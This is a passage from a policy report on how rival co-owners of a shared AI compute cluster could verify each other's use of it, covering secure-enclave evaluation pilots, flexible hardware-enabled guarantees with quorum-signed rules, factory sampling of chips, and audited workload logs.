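Co-owners can monitor the building for physical tampering. Ansari argues that hardware for governing AI should aim to make tampering evident, as the IAEA's inspections do, since no chip will resist every attack by a state. Baker and colleagues suggest physical monitoring, for example with cameras that show signs of any interference. Members of a shared cluster could write such measures into the contract before the first server arrived and make a member other than the operator responsible for them, much as the senior Australian at Pine Gap is in charge of physical security there. If monitoring showed that someone had opened a server, the owners could stop trusting its reports and ask NVIDIA to revoke its certificates, but the certificates would stay valid if nobody noticed the break-in.

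The operator can also cut the power. NVIDIA's guarantees don't cover this either, but the operator wouldn't get the model by doing it, because resetting a GPU destroys the keys that protect its data. A member whose workload stopped halfway would have valid reports from the start of the job, but couldn't tell from them whether a fault had stopped it or someone had stopped it deliberately.

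## Trials of enclaves between parties that keep secrets from each other

Attestation can show co-owners which program a server started, but they still have to agree on a program that none of them has reason to fear. Several groups have tried this on a small scale with AI safety tests. Typically, one party has a secret model and the other has secret test questions. The questions are secret because a developer who knows them can train a model to answer them.

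### Five biology questions and a public model

The first trial to put an NVIDIA GPU enclave between two organisations took place in 2024. OpenMined, a non-profit that develops privacy software, ran it with staff from Anthropic and the UK AI Safety Institute, since renamed the AI Security Institute. The enclave was meant to hide Anthropic's model from the institute and the institute's questions from Anthropic. According to *Secure Enclaves for AI Evaluation*, by Trask, Yesilyurt and colleagues, the trial used public stand-ins for both. The model was GPT-2, which anyone can download, and the questions were five rows from CAMEL-bio, a public biology dataset. Since a leak would have harmed nobody, the trial was more a test of the procedure than of how well the enclave protects secrets.

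Anthropic and the institute each set up a server to hold their own material. Each also supplied a mock version with the same format and invented contents. The enclave was on a third machine, in Microsoft's cloud, with an AMD processor and an H100. The trial then went as follows:

1. A researcher studied the mock versions and used them to write the testing program, without access to either secret.
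2. The researcher submitted the program with rules on what it could use as input, how it could run and who would receive the output.
3. Both sides read the code and the rules, could check the enclave's attestation for themselves, and signed their approval. Either could refuse.
4. The two servers sent the real model and questions to the enclave over encrypted links. The enclave ran the program, sent the result to the researcher and shut down, erasing whatever was left.

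Both sides could also review a log of every action in the project. *Enabling External Scrutiny of AI Systems with Privacy-Enhancing Technologies* (Beers and Toner, 2025) adds that the enclave produced certificates to prove that it had run only the code both sides approved.

The whole process took 28 minutes and 3 seconds, with everyone on one call. Beers and Toner give a looser figure of "under two hours" for the run. Moving the files, running the test and returning the result took only 1 minute and 11 seconds. The other 27 minutes or so went on writing and approving a short program that put five questions to GPT-2, a small public model. Trask and colleagues consider this delay the main finding, and they want future research to find ways of avoiding it. They don't report how well GPT-2 did, though five questions are too few for the result to mean much.

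The participants said the process had shown a lot of technical detail, and they wanted a simpler indicator, like the padlock a web browser shows for a secure connection. Such an indicator would suit a busy customer, but a co-owner that distrusts its partners should be more careful, because whoever designs the indicator decides what it checks.

The trial also exposed some things that a real developer or evaluator might want to hide. The researcher could see the model's full architecture, and Anthropic could read the institute's testing code, though not its questions. Trask and colleagues warn that in larger clusters, the timing of messages between GPUs might also reveal information about the model.

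*Designing for Secure Enclave Collaboration*, a designer's account of related work for OpenMined, also found that human problems caused more difficulty than technical ones. The main problems identified in interviews and workshops with AI companies, auditors and researchers were the effort of reaching agreement, unclear rules and security guarantees that were hard to interpret. The designer made a prototype that let each party discuss and vote on a proposed program.

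### Real secrets and hidden code

OpenMined itself later wrote in *OpenMined's PySyft used for first double-blind evaluation of a proprietary, frontier-class AI model* that the 2024 trial had missed the central goal of protecting two organisations' actual secrets. Two pilots with Google DeepMind came much closer in 2026. *Piloting the world's first double-blind AI evaluations* (Isaac, Messing and Lum, 2026) announced them that August. The pilots evaluated Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, whose weights Google keeps private.

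AVERI, a research institute for AI auditing, tested the model with prompts that the benchmark organisation MLCommons had held in reserve and that no model had ever processed. Singapore's AI Safety Institute used its own private prompts, designed to draw out content harmful in Singapore's context. The evaluators couldn't see the weights, and Google couldn't see the prompts or the model's answers.

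These pilots raised the harder question of how to approve code that its owner wants to keep secret. Google's inference code could reveal how its model works, so Google had good reason not to show it to an evaluator. *Double Blind Evals* (Trask, Messing and colleagues, 2026) proposes that each side black out the sensitive passages of its code. Software then confirms that the hidden passages use only functions from an agreed list, none of which can send data out of the enclave. A hidden passage might multiply two tables of numbers, for example, but it couldn't open a network connection. The evaluator can then be fairly confident that the hidden code won't leak its questions.

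The same method would be less useful to co-owners who want to know what a rival is training. A weather model and a military model both rely on multiplying large tables of numbers, so a list of permitted functions wouldn't distinguish them. The method could still stop one member's code from stealing another's data, which is useful on a shared machine.

AVERI had to accept less than the full design. Google's model used proprietary components, and the team decided that rebuilding it from open-source parts would take too much engineering. Some of the code was therefore neither inspected nor checked against the list, which AVERI knew when it agreed to go ahead. The trial also had a problem similar to one that Huawei's inspectors faced in Britain. Outsiders can read the source code of the enclave's operating system, but they can't rebuild an identical copy because the build requires private signing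 keys.

Google's several roles in the pilot are more worrying for a suspicious co-owner. Trask and colleagues explain that an enclave protects its users as long as the cloud provider and the chip manufacturer don't collude against them. In the pilot, Google was the cloud provider and also owned the model, and a Google service signed and verified the attestation report. They acknowledge that this requires more trust in Google. That was probably acceptable for a public-spirited test of a commercial model, but on a shared cluster it would be equivalent to letting the member under inspection run the data center and verify the attestation reports.

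The technical report on these pilots gives no scores or running times, but it confirms the lesson from 2024 that legal agreements and code review now delay such tests more than slow hardware does.

### Test results that outsiders can check

In the OpenMined trials, the result went only to the parties. *Attestable Audits* (Schnabl, Hugenroth and colleagues, 2025) presents a system that also lets outsiders check the result. The developer and the auditor each send encrypted material to a new enclave, which runs the test and publishes a single overall result in a public log, with an attestation that ties the result to hashes of the model, the testing code and the test data. When the developer later offers the model to users, it loads the model into another enclave, which stops if the model's hash doesn't match the one in the log. Each answer then comes with an attestation that links it to the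 audited model and the published result.

This last step would help a co-owner that uses the shared model remotely and suspects the operator has swapped in a different one. It would work only if the operator always runs the model inside an enclave, so the owners would have to require that in their contract.

Code approval also works differently. The auditor and a regulator agree on the testing code, which the developer can't read. To protect the developer, the enclave runs the code in a sandbox, a closed-off area where it can't interfere with the rest of the system. If rival co-owners have no regulator they all trust, they would probably insist on reading the code themselves.

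Schnabl and colleagues built a prototype on Amazon's cloud with Llama 3.1, an open model with 8 billion weights. Amazon's enclaves ran on ordinary CPUs and had little memory, so the team had to compress the model to 4 bits per weight. The prototype ran 500 prompts from each of three tests, which covered general knowledge, summarising and toxic conversation.

| Set-up | Tokens per second | Cost per 100,000 tokens |
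|---|---:|---:|
| Enclave on four CPU cores | 1.84 | $5.80 |
| Four CPU cores without an enclave | 2.04 | $2.61 |
| GPU without an enclave | 202 | $0.12 |

At these speeds, a 500-token answer takes about four and a half minutes in the enclave and two and a half seconds on the GPU. The paper's headline figure is that its method costs 21.7 times as much as using a GPU, but this matches the price of the CPU without an enclave. At the prices in the table, the enclave costs about 48 times as much as the GPU.

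Most of that gap comes from using CPUs. The enclave itself reduced the speed by only a tenth, and it doubled the cost mainly because it needed a larger rented machine. The paper predicted that enclaves on GPUs would reduce the overhead to perhaps five times. The much smaller losses that Asad and Grunseid later measured suggest that cost is no longer a serious objection to such tests.

Compression also reduced accuracy. The compressed model in the enclave got 51.4 per cent of the general knowledge questions right, against 58.9 per cent for the full-precision model on the GPU. The design allows an enclave to attest that a compressed model came from a particular original, but the test score still measures only the compressed model.

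Everyone involved also has to trust the enclave's maker, which here was Amazon. Schnabl and colleagues suggest running the same audit on several makers' hardware, so that each party can rely on whichever attestation it trusts. This would appeal to co-owners from rival countries. But every enclave would hold the secret model and questions, and a flaw in any of them could leak both.

### A testbed for deliberate attacks

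Nobody in these trials was trying to cheat, so they provide little evidence of how the arrangements would cope with someone who was. A testbed described in Lucid Computing's *Building an adversarial testbed for AI verification in Europe* is meant to find out. Lucid develops verification technology, so it has a commercial interest in the outcome. It is fitting its equipment to two servers, each with eight H100s, at a government-funded research institute that it doesn't name. The servers will run the institute's real workloads, and the equipment has to support three claims:

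- where the chips are, based on identities anchored in the hardware
- how the institute is using them, based on comparing a signed description of each job with measurements of the servers' activity
- which model is loaded, based on attestation from a TEE

The second claim is the most interesting for co-owners because it involves checking a declared workload against evidence from outside the user's software. A small controller starts before the rest of the server, checks the firmware and signs electrical power readings. Other devices limit network traffic and record measurements of it, but not its contents. A separate computer inside the cluster compares this evidence with the job description and issues a signed receipt. Each receipt is linked to the previous one, so a missing receipt would be detectable.

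The institute has authority over the red team, the group that will attack the system. It writes the test plan without showing it to Lucid in advance, and the two sides agree before testing how to publish the results, including bad ones. Since the institute also operates the servers, the attackers should have much the same physical access as the operator of a shared cluster, which makes the test more realistic than one run over the internet.

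Lucid Computing has several targets for the next 18 months. Its system should estimate computing from power readings to within 10 per cent of H100 benchmarks, and detect when GPUs are moved without authorisation or network traffic exceeds agreed limits. Lucid must also fix every serious vulnerability that the red team finds. The announcement describes a project at its start, so these targets are not yet results. Even if Lucid meets them, a 10 per cent error on a cluster of 10,000 GPUs would equal the work of 1,000 GPUs.

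Lucid describes the system as "not a treaty-grade verification stack" and says that nobody has solved how to scale from two servers to 100,000 chips. The hardest part is installing so many devices and checking that each is installed properly. The system also can't verify what happens on servers without the equipment. Co-owners of a new cluster can avoid this gap more easily, because they can refuse to let a server into the building until it has the equipment.

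### From a short test to a training run

The trials most closely match what a shared cluster would need after training has finished. A member could test the joint model with its own secret questions, and the others could check the testing program before it ran. Harack (2026), in *AI Verification*, argues that the approach tried by OpenMined, Anthropic and the British institute could be used at scale today. That seems plausible for many separate tests on models that fit in one protected server.

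The Gemini pilots used a single GPU with 80 gigabytes of memory, far less than a training run needs. *AViD Workshop 2026* (2026), a report by the research organisation FAR.AI on a meeting of more than 100 researchers and engineers, finds that current confidential computing is typically unsuitable for large-scale training and for running the most powerful models, whose weights take up several terabytes.

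The length of a training run also makes joint approval harder. Engineers may need to change the code during the run, for instance to fix a fault, and each change gives the program a new hash that the owners have to approve. If engineers made two changes a day for 100 days, and each approval took the 27 minutes that the OpenMined participants needed, approvals would take 90 hours in total. Training code is far longer than a program for asking five questions, so the actual time would probably be much higher.

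A test can also release a score and erase everything else, but a training run has to save its weights regularly so that it can resume after a breakdown, and its final product is what the owners want to protect. The owners would need to decide who stores the encrypted copies and who holds the keys, questions that the trials did not need to settle.

AVERI could accept some uninspected code because it wanted the pilot to succeed, but a rival state would have to consider that the uninspected part might be the important one. A hostile member could also use its right of approval to refuse reasonable tests or delay another member's work. Beers and Toner point out that OpenMined's method has so far let model owners reject any request, and suggest that the law could require companies to accept important research. Co-owners could similarly list in their contract the tests that no member may refuse.

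Like Baker and colleagues, Harack doubts that confidential computing would withstand a determined state, but considers it good enough for commercial models. The FAR.AI report recommends adding measurements from outside the chips, such as power readings, when a hostile state controls the data centre. These measurements are less precise but may be harder for the operator to manipulate.

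## Flexible hardware-enabled guarantees and chip rules set by a quorum of states

In the enclave trials, every party had to trust the company that made the hardware. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (Petrie, Aarne and colleagues, April 2025) proposes a security device for AI chips called a flexible hardware-enabled guarantee, or flexHEG. Rival states could inspect the device, and no state could change its rules alone. ARIA, a British government research agency, commissioned the three-part report.

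The idea of flexible hardware-enabled guarantees came from David Dalrymple, a co-author of the 2025 report. In his original version, each chip would enforce an agreed set of rules without reporting to anyone, so no authority would need to know who owned it or where it was. The less ambitious 2025 report concludes that a chip probably couldn't check many of the rules states would want, and that early devices would need physical inspections, which require a register of chips. Co-owners lose little by keeping a register, since they already know where their chips are.

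The report mostly covers treaties between states with their own data centres. But such a treaty would give several states shared control over the same chips, which co-owners of a cluster also need.

### A second processor beside every AI chip

A flexHEG device has two main parts, a guarantee processor and a secure enclosure. The guarantee processor is a small general-purpose processor between the AI chip and the outside world. The enclosure surrounds the guarantee processor, the AI chip and the chip's memory. If sensors detect an attempt to break in, the device erases its secrets, including the key it uses to sign statements. The owners can also choose a version that responds by permanently disabling the AI chip.

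Petrie and Aarne (2025), in *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees*, prefer to put the guarantee processor on the only path by which data and instructions reach the AI chip. It could then read everything that goes in or out. It might also read the chip's memory, which holds the model's weights during training. It might then compare all this with power readings and the chip's performance counters, so that a dishonest user would have to make every source agree.

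This design treats the AI chip as a black box, so the owners wouldn't have to trust its maker as much as they do when they rely on attestation from an NVIDIA GPU. They might not need a new AI chip either. Petrie and Aarne's preferred shortcut is to replace or reprogram the network interface controller, which connects a server to the rest of the cluster and can come from a different manufacturer than the AI chip.

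The guarantee processor would record its observations in signed receipts. Suppose chip A performs 2,000 operations and sends the result to chip B, which performs another 1,000 and sends its result back. A single running total would count A's work twice and reach 5,000. Each device therefore keeps a separate count for every chip that contributed, which gives the correct total of 3,000. The devices can then combine these receipts into one statement, for example that a model took fewer than a certain number of operations to train, and the other owners see only that statement.

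Receipts could support several claims that matter to co-owners:

- which data went into a model, identified by its hashes
- which tests the user ran during training, and with what results
- which devices have ever received the weights
- that the declared workloads account for the whole capacity of the cluster, which leaves no room for an undeclared one

The last claim is a balance of chip-hours modelled on nuclear bookkeeping, but it uses signed measurements instead of the operator's records. In *Faster AI Diffusion Through Hardware-Based Verification*, Ammann and Dalrymple add that a data centre could prove it hadn't altered or sabotaged the workloads it hosts, which would be useful to a member that trains its model in a rival's building.

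The device can't detect what anyone does with a result. In an example from Petrie and colleagues, a model searches for security flaws, and the computation looks the same whether the user means to repair the flaws or exploit them. Some claims, such as that a model is "safe", are also too vague for a chip to check, so a person would have to read the detailed receipts, perhaps in a controlled room.

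The owners could configure the device to enforce rules as well as report, by letting it block the AI chip. It might stop a training run that exceeds an agreed size, require regular tests, or prevent weights from being sent to any device outside an approved group. The rule about weights is probably the most valuable to co-owners, because no inventory can show that someone has copied a model. But anyone who can change the rules could remove this protection.

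### Unanimity or a supermajority

The guarantee processor would accept new firmware, and any new rules it contains, only if enough authorised parties had signed it. Petrie and Aarne give the procedure in pseudocode. The device computes a hash of the new firmware and checks each signature against a list of authorised signers. It counts each signer once and installs the update when it has *k* valid signatures from the *n* parties on the list. Small adjustments could need fewer signatures than a change to the whole system. An update can also change the list of signers or the number of signatures required, so co-owners would have good reason to set the highest threshold for such updates.

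Aarne and Petrie (2025), in *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees*, discuss the choices in the most detail. In their basic arrangement, a small group of "approvers", probably major states or blocs, must all sign every new rule. They argue that unanimity makes it hard for anyone to use the rules for their own political ends, because a rule passes only if every approver thinks the danger it addresses is real.

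Unanimity is slow, though, and it lets the most risk-tolerant approver decide how strict the rules are. Adding approvers gives more protection against abuse but makes both problems worse. Aarne and Petrie suggest that smaller states could share one approver's seat. On a jointly owned cluster, a member could also veto any new rule aimed at its conduct, as each government can in Urenco's Joint Committee.

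If a supermajority of owners, such as any five of seven, can pass a rule, one stubborn member can't block it. Aarne and Petrie see some appeal in letting a large majority restrain a state that is becoming too powerful, and they think states might agree to this if none knew which of them would be outvoted. But the majority could also use its power against a member unfairly. For example, it could slow down a type of chip or model that mainly one state uses, perhaps to force that state to share its technology.

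A state or group must hold *n* − *k* + 1 votes to block a rule that needs *k* of *n*, so in the five-of-seven case it needs three. Aarne and Petrie give *n* − *k*, which is one too few. They expect every major state to bargain for enough votes to block rules by itself, which would in effect make its approval necessary for every rule. Forethought's plan for an AGI project fits this prediction, since the United States could block any major decision alone.

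### Rules that expire

A new rule won't work if a member can decline to install it. Aarne and Petrie would therefore give every update a limited lifetime, for example three months, tracked by a clock inside the device. If nobody installs a newer update in time, the chip locks. Early versions might last only a month so that the owners could fix bugs quickly. A signed update can arrive by any route, so the scheme also works for a cluster with no internet connection.

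Expiry is also the only reliable way to switch off a chip remotely, according to Petrie and colleagues. The chip's owner controls what reaches it and could block a shutdown command, but can't produce a renewal without the signatures.

If every approver had to sign, this would let any one of them stop every chip by refusing. Aarne and Petrie worry that an approver could use that threat to extract concessions. They worry more about an approver that had already found a way around the device on its own chips, since it could shut down everyone else's.

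Their remedy is to make it easier to extend the current rules than to pass new ones. If talks on an update fail, some fraction of the approvers can keep the existing version running. The choice of fraction matters a great deal. For a cluster with three owners, it works out like this:

| Signatures needed to extend the current rules | Fewest owners who can lock the chips by refusing | Fewest owners who can keep old rules in force |
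|---:|---:|---:|
| 1 of 3 | 3 | 1 |
| 2 of 3 | 2 | 2 |
| 3 of 3 | 1 | 3 |

If extending a rule takes only one owner's signature, no owner can extract concessions from the others by refusing to sign. But an owner could publicly agree to a stricter rule and secretly extend the old one for some of its chips. If it takes two signatures, an owner would need another owner's help to do this, but any two owners could threaten to withhold their signatures from the third.

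Aarne and Petrie suggest several protections against a secret extension. The chips could attest to the version they are running and refuse to go back to an earlier one. Each approver's signing key could also be inside a flexHEG device that numbers everything it signs, which might make it impossible to sign two conflicting versions. They leave the details of this signing scheme to further research. In a treaty, a state might avoid the version check by claiming that some chips had gone missing. Co-owners could check such a claim more easily, because they can count the chips in the building.

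Aarne and Petrie also consider accepting, and even welcoming, the veto. If AI development could harm everyone, perhaps it should continue only while all the major parties consent. That is a reasonable argument for a treaty about dangerous models, but it is less attractive to co-owners who have spent billions on a machine and could lose the use of it in a dispute over access time.

### Switching off one member's share

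A rule normally applies to every chip, so if the owners share a pool of processors, as LUMI's do, a member that lets the rules expire also loses its own computing time. That should discourage it from doing so. Petrie and colleagues also describe operating licences, which let an authority single out particular devices. A device that needs a licence stops working when the licence expires.

Licences are useful against theft, since the authority can decline to renew those of stolen chips. On a cluster where each member has its own servers, however, whoever issued the licences could disable a rival's share and leave the rest running. The number of signatures again decides who has the power:

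- If any one of several governments can issue a licence, a chip stops only when they all refuse.
- If every government has to sign, each of them has an off-switch for every chip.

Forethought's proposal to give the leaders of every founding member access to kill switches resembles the version in which all members must sign. A member that fears a rival will seize the data centre might want that version, while one that depends on the cluster for its research would prefer to need only one friendly member's signature.

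Petrie and colleagues propose a gentler option called a binding commitment. An owner puts its own chips under a rule that even it can't remove for a fixed time, and the others can verify this. If each party promises to renew well before its commitment ends, a missed renewal gives the others some warning. This seems to suit members with separate servers, because no member gains power over another's share.

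Chips could also have a baseline ruleset, a permanent set of permissions that they fall back on instead of locking when their rules or licences expire. Petrie and colleagues compare it to a bill of rights. It might allow any computation on a cluster too small and too poorly connected to be dangerous, as well as specific workloads that the authorities had permanently approved, such as running a certain model with its safeguards on.

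Aarne and Petrie argue that a generous baseline would make the other choices less fraught. The parties might not need a way to extend expired rules, and a state might accept being outvoted if it could fall back on the baseline. A major state probably still wouldn't accept indefinite exclusion from frontier research. For co-owners, a baseline could keep the joint model available to everyone during a dispute while blocking work on the next one, which would give them all a reason to settle.

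The baseline has to be hard to change to protect anyone, so mistakes in it would also be hard to fix. Aarne and Petrie consider a baseline too difficult for the first generation of devices. They have similar doubts about rules that limit future rules, because nobody knows how to define "unfair to one state" precisely enough for a chip to apply. A simpler version is a ratchet, under which rules can only become looser. The owners could achieve this by making updates voluntary, but then they couldn't add a restriction after an accident or force anyone to repair a security flaw.

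### Reporting or enforcing

Aarne and Petrie think an agreement based only on reporting would probably be more stable than one in which the chips enforce rules. If a state stops complying with a reporting agreement, the others can respond at once. Under chip-enforced rules, a state that has secretly bypassed the controls on its own chips can ignore the rules while its rivals are still bound by them.

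They support the general claim that agreements can last with a simple model of two rival blocs. Keeping the agreement is worth 1 to each side, and winning an AI race is worth *W*. Losing the race, or a catastrophe that ruins both sides, is worth nothing. If an uncontrolled race has a probability *c* of catastrophe, and the side that breaks the agreement first would otherwise win with probability *p*, breaking it doesn't pay as long as

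*W* × (1 − *c*) × *p* < 1.

With *W* at 1.5 and *c* at 10 per cent, the first to defect would need more than a 74 per cent chance of winning. If *W* is 2, meaning that winning is worth twice as much as the agreement, the figure falls to about 56 per cent, and a slight head start might be enough.

The argument for reporting is weaker on a shared cluster. Treaty partners can respond to a violation with their own data centres, but co-owners' computers are all in one building under one operator. If the operator's state breaks the agreement, the other owners may lose access to the cluster. They therefore have more reason than treaty partners to want some rules enforced in hardware, particularly the rule that keeps model weights on the cluster.

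### Trusting a device that a rival helped to build

These voting arrangements offer little protection if one member has a secret way into the device. Aarne and Petrie would start with existing security chips, but they warn that commercial designs are often closely tied to a manufacturer's other products. Open designs are better because every owner can inspect them. Two open-source projects, OpenTitan and Caliptra, already provide security components that a guarantee processor could build on.

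An open design can still contain a weakness that reviewers miss. Aarne and Petrie mention the long-standing suspicion that the US National Security Agency deliberately weakened two encryption standards. They therefore suggest that rivals design some parts together from the start and justify each choice to one another. A choice that one side couldn't defend would look suspicious. Joint design matters most for the enclosure, because engineers can't prove a physical barrier correct the way they sometimes can with software.

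If the rivals can't work together even to that extent, each of two blocs could design and make its own guarantee processor to the same specification. Everything would pass through both processors, and the device would lock if their outputs differed, so a backdoor in only one would be of little use. Countries outside the two blocs could trust the device too, unless they expected the blocs to collude. Aarne and Petrie suggest that doubling the security parts might raise their cost from, say, 5 per cent to 10 per cent of the price of the AI chip, which they don't consider prohibitive.

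This arrangement protects secrets and rules better than it protects access. If a mismatch locks the device, a faulty or hostile processor from either bloc can stop the chip, so each bloc could still threaten to disable its rival's share. Petrie and Aarne acknowledge the risk of sabotage and also describe a version with three processors from different manufacturers, in which two can outvote the third.

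The two blocs would still need an enclosure they both trusted to protect the part that compares the outputs. One suggestion is to put one bloc's enclosure inside the other's. Another is for each bloc to build the enclosures for its rival's chips, since each would want its rival's chips enclosed as securely as possible. The second option works only if each chip belongs to one bloc, so it would suit a cluster in which the blocs own separate servers but not a common pool.

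The enclosure is the weakest part of the proposal. Petrie and Aarne believe that a state could probably break into the best enclosures available, though they can't estimate the cost per device. AI chips are also harder to enclose securely than ordinary security hardware, because a current chip can give off 1,200 watts of heat, which has to escape through the casing, and chips often need repair. Meta's training run for Llama 3 used 16,000 GPUs and was interrupted 466 times in 54 days, and confirmed hardware problems caused 78 per cent of the unexpected interruptions. An enclosure that nobody may open would therefore need spare chips inside.

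For now, Petrie and Aarne recommend seals, locks and cameras that reveal a break-in afterwards. Co-owners could check these more easily than treaty inspectors could, since all the devices are in one place. Other researchers try to avoid needing a mutually trusted chip by recording network traffic and recomputing samples of the work.

### Testing one chip in a thousand

Even if the design is sound, someone could tamper with the chips at the factory. Aarne and Petrie propose that representatives of each major bloc be present during production and that someone other than the manufacturer do the testing. Customers would receive chips at random, so that nobody could arrange to buy a tampered batch. Inspectors would intensively test about one in 1,000 finished devices, including by imaging some of the chips in detail to compare them with the design.

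Suppose an attacker slips 1,000 compromised chips into production. Each has a 0.999 chance of escaping selection, so the chance that all of them escape is 0.999^1000, or about 37 per cent. The inspectors therefore pick at least one with probability 1 − 0.999^1000, about 63 per cent. (The report's footnote mislabels this figure as the chance of picking none.) The same sum gives very different results for other numbers of chips:

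| Compromised chips | Chance of testing at least one |
|---:|---:|
| 1 | 0.1% |
| 10 | 1% |
| 100 | 10% |
| 1,000 | 63% |
| 3,000 | 95% |

These figures assume that the test always recognises a compromised chip, and even then sampling is reassuring only against large-scale cheating. Someone who wants to train a forbidden model needs many compromised chips and so runs a real risk of discovery. Aarne and Petrie note that stealing a model may take only one compromised chip, and the sample would miss that chip 999 times out of 1,000. To have a 95 per cent chance of finding at least one of ten compromised chips, inspectors would have to test about a quarter of all the chips produced. Sampling is a useful backup to supervising the factory, but it protects poorly against theft of a model's weights.

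### What existed by late 2026

The 2025 report mentions one flexHEG prototype, which takes high-resolution power measurements. Petrie and Aarne set out a research programme for the rest, which would cost $10 million to $100 million. They wanted devices ready for large data centres by 2027, but their own estimates make that look optimistic. Fitting the parts to existing servers could take two to four years if it went smoothly. Building the device into new products would take chip designers one to four years, and those products might take another 2.7 to 3.9 years to replace older chips in frontier work.

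Several related projects have funding or working components, but each covers only part of the proposal. The US Department of Defense's *Secure Edge* (2025) describes a prototype, led by Northrop Grumman, that pairs a separate security component with an NVIDIA GPU. The GPU may process critical data only after the component has checked that the surroundings are safe. This is similar to flexHEG's hardware, but it serves one government and gives no other party any control.

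*A new open standard locks AI weights to approved hardware* (Pogorelec, 2026) reports on the Weight Custody Manifest from the company OPAQUE. The manifest has much the same aim as a flexHEG rule against moving weights elsewhere, but its public demonstration used synthetic evidence instead of evidence from real chips.

Verifying chip location has attracted more practical interest because it helps to enforce export controls. A call for proposals, *New funding round on hardware-enabled mechanisms (HEMs)*, offered to fund a prototype that estimates a chip's location from how quickly it answers servers in known places. In December 2026, NVIDIA began requiring cloud companies outside the United States to run its Fleet Intelligence verification software and said it would send inspectors to their sites, according to *Buying Nvidia GPUs overseas now comes with new strict guidelines attached* (Udinmwen,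 2026). These checks operate on a commercial scale, but a single American company sets the terms.

The parts that would matter most to rival co-owners are still proposals. The quorum for changing rules exists only as a page of pseudocode. Aarne and Petrie describe the matching processors from two blocs in a few paragraphs and leave the technical details for later.

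## Workload logs and power readings as evidence of use

Devices like flexHEG may be years away, but an operator can already log every workload, and a co-owner can clamp a sensor around a power cable. In November 2026, the AI Futures Project, a research group that forecasts AI development, published a detailed plan for workload logs, and Tom Kimpson of the University of Melbourne published an experiment with this kind of sensor. The plan is for AI companies that want to prove they are slowing down, and the experiment used a single GPU, so neither applies directly to a cluster that rivals own together.

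### What goes into the log

The AI Futures Project wants frontier companies to delay developing more capable AI, and calls this "pacing". As a first step, *Verified Compute Allocation Disclosures as a Foundational Governance Tool* (Lifland, 2026) proposes that companies regularly report how they use their compute and that outside auditors verify the reports. A company that promised to cut back could then prove to its competitors that it had done so.

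Dean and Larsen (2026), in *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, work out how to produce the reports. Each company would keep a database that accounts for all its computing in GPU-hours. One GPU-hour is the use of one GPU for one hour, so a job that occupies 1,000 GPUs for four days uses 96,000. Each entry in the database covers one workload and gives its GPU-hours, the type of GPU and the time window. The other details depend on the type of workload:

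| Workload | User | Other details in the entry |
|---|---|---|
| Research and development (R&D), including training | Owner of the job | Code and datasets; links to jobs and AI agents it started, and to any agent that started it |
| Inference for customers | Access key or login | Model; number of tokens; transcript; whether the results feed into training |
| Inference for the company's own use | Access key | Model; number of tokens; transcript; links to R&D jobs it launched |
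| Monitoring | Owner of the job | Model; number of tokens; transcript; links to the workloads it monitors |

The log leaves out transcripts where the company has agreed not to retain a user's data.

The first entry in Dean and Larsen's sample log is for an R&D job that used 96,000 GPU-hours on NVIDIA's GB200 chips. It lists the owner's username, a program called train.py and a dataset called web-mix-v9. An entry for the company's own inference lists an access key, a model called m6-preview and a total of 6.2 million tokens.

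Workload log entries contain more than EuroHPC's job records, which are good evidence of how much computing a project used but not of what it was for. An auditor who doubts the label on a training job can open the code and the dataset. A dataset name such as web-mix-v9 proves little by itself, so the user should also make a cryptographic commitment to the dataset file when the job starts.

The same details make the log sensitive. In Dean and Larsen's plan, the public sees percentages and a few project descriptions, while the entries stay inside the company. Rival co-owners could similarly share the totals with every member and show the full entries only to an auditor they all accept. They might find it hard to agree on that auditor, who could read about everyone's work.

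### From entries to percentages

The company then converts the GPU-hours into a common unit, such as hours on an H100, because newer chips do more work per hour. If one new chip counted as three H100s, the 96,000-hour job would count as 288,000 H100-hours, so the choice of ratio can change the result a good deal. Casper, Bailey and Schreier warn in *Practical Principles for AI Cost and Compute Accounting* that such technical ambiguities create loopholes in rules that depend on amounts of computing. Co-owners who fill a cluster with identical chips mostly avoid this problem.

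Next, AI systems and human reviewers sort the workloads into those that advance AI capabilities and those that don't. Work that helps both capabilities and safety counts as capabilities work. The company also estimates idle time, which includes spare chips, breakdowns and new racks not yet in use. The first column of figures below shows Dean and Larsen's example of the result. The second shows the same company after it has moved computing away from capabilities work.

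| Use of computing | Before | After |
|---|---:|---:|
| Capabilities R&D | 64% | 19% |
| Serving customers, where the results feed into training | 2% | 1% |
| Other service to customers | 19% | 51% |
| Safeguards that check for misuse | 4% | 11% |
| Other R&D | 4% | 11% |
| Idle | 7% | 7% |

The first two rows add up to the capabilities total, which falls from 66 to 20 per cent. (The 1 per cent in the second column is that 20 per cent minus the 19 per cent for R&D.) Customer service appears twice because a company can train its next model on customers' conversations with the current one.

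A cluster of 10,000 identical GPUs provides 3.36 million GPU-hours in a fortnight. With the first set of percentages, capabilities work would use about 2.2 million of them, and about 235,000 would be idle. The training job, at 96,000 GPU-hours, would use just under 3 per cent of the total.

Co-owners would need other categories, probably one for each member and each permitted purpose, and they would have the same trouble with borderline cases. Westover and Sheffield (2026), in *How should we define "capabilities activities" for the purpose of pacing?*, accept that the boundary is fuzzy and would rather count too much as capabilities work than too little. Co-owners with a limit on military work could likewise count every doubtful job towards it. Westover and Sheffield also treat jobs that need little computing as negligible, which co-owners couldn't always safely do.

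*How to pace the US frontier*, an earlier proposal from the same group (AI Futures Project), largely avoids the need to draw this line. It would require a company to publish nearly all the code and results from the computing it sets aside for safety research. A company that secretly used that computing to improve its models would then be giving the improvements to its competitors. Members of a shared cluster might accept such a rule for climate models, which they would often publish anyway, but they are unlikely to accept it for their most valuable work.

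### What the auditors check

Under Dean and Larsen's plan, the company might publish its percentages every two weeks, along with the method behind them, any discrepancies the auditor couldn't resolve and an estimated error rate. It would also describe perhaps 30 non-capabilities projects, drawn at random in proportion to the computing they used. A project that used a tenth of that category's computing would have about a 96 per cent chance of appearing at least once in 30 draws (1 − 0.9^30), while one that used a hundredth would have about a 26 per cent chance.

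According to Lifland, auditors have to confirm that the computing they can see matches the percentages and that the company has no other computing hidden from them. The second task is easier for co-owners, who only need to account for the chips in their own building.

The first part requires more access. *How to pace the US frontier* suggests auditors who work like privileged employees and check, for instance, that computing reported as serving customers was really used for that. On a shared cluster, such auditors would resemble the Australian staff at Pine Gap, but they would also have to read other members' code.

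Dean and Larsen also want companies to report through a channel where false statements are punished, such as their financial disclosures. They expect this to make chief executives and boards check their companies' figures more carefully, though it wouldn't stop a determined executive from lying. An operator that answers to a government has less reason to fear a financial regulator, so co-owners would need their own penalty, such as the loss of computing time.

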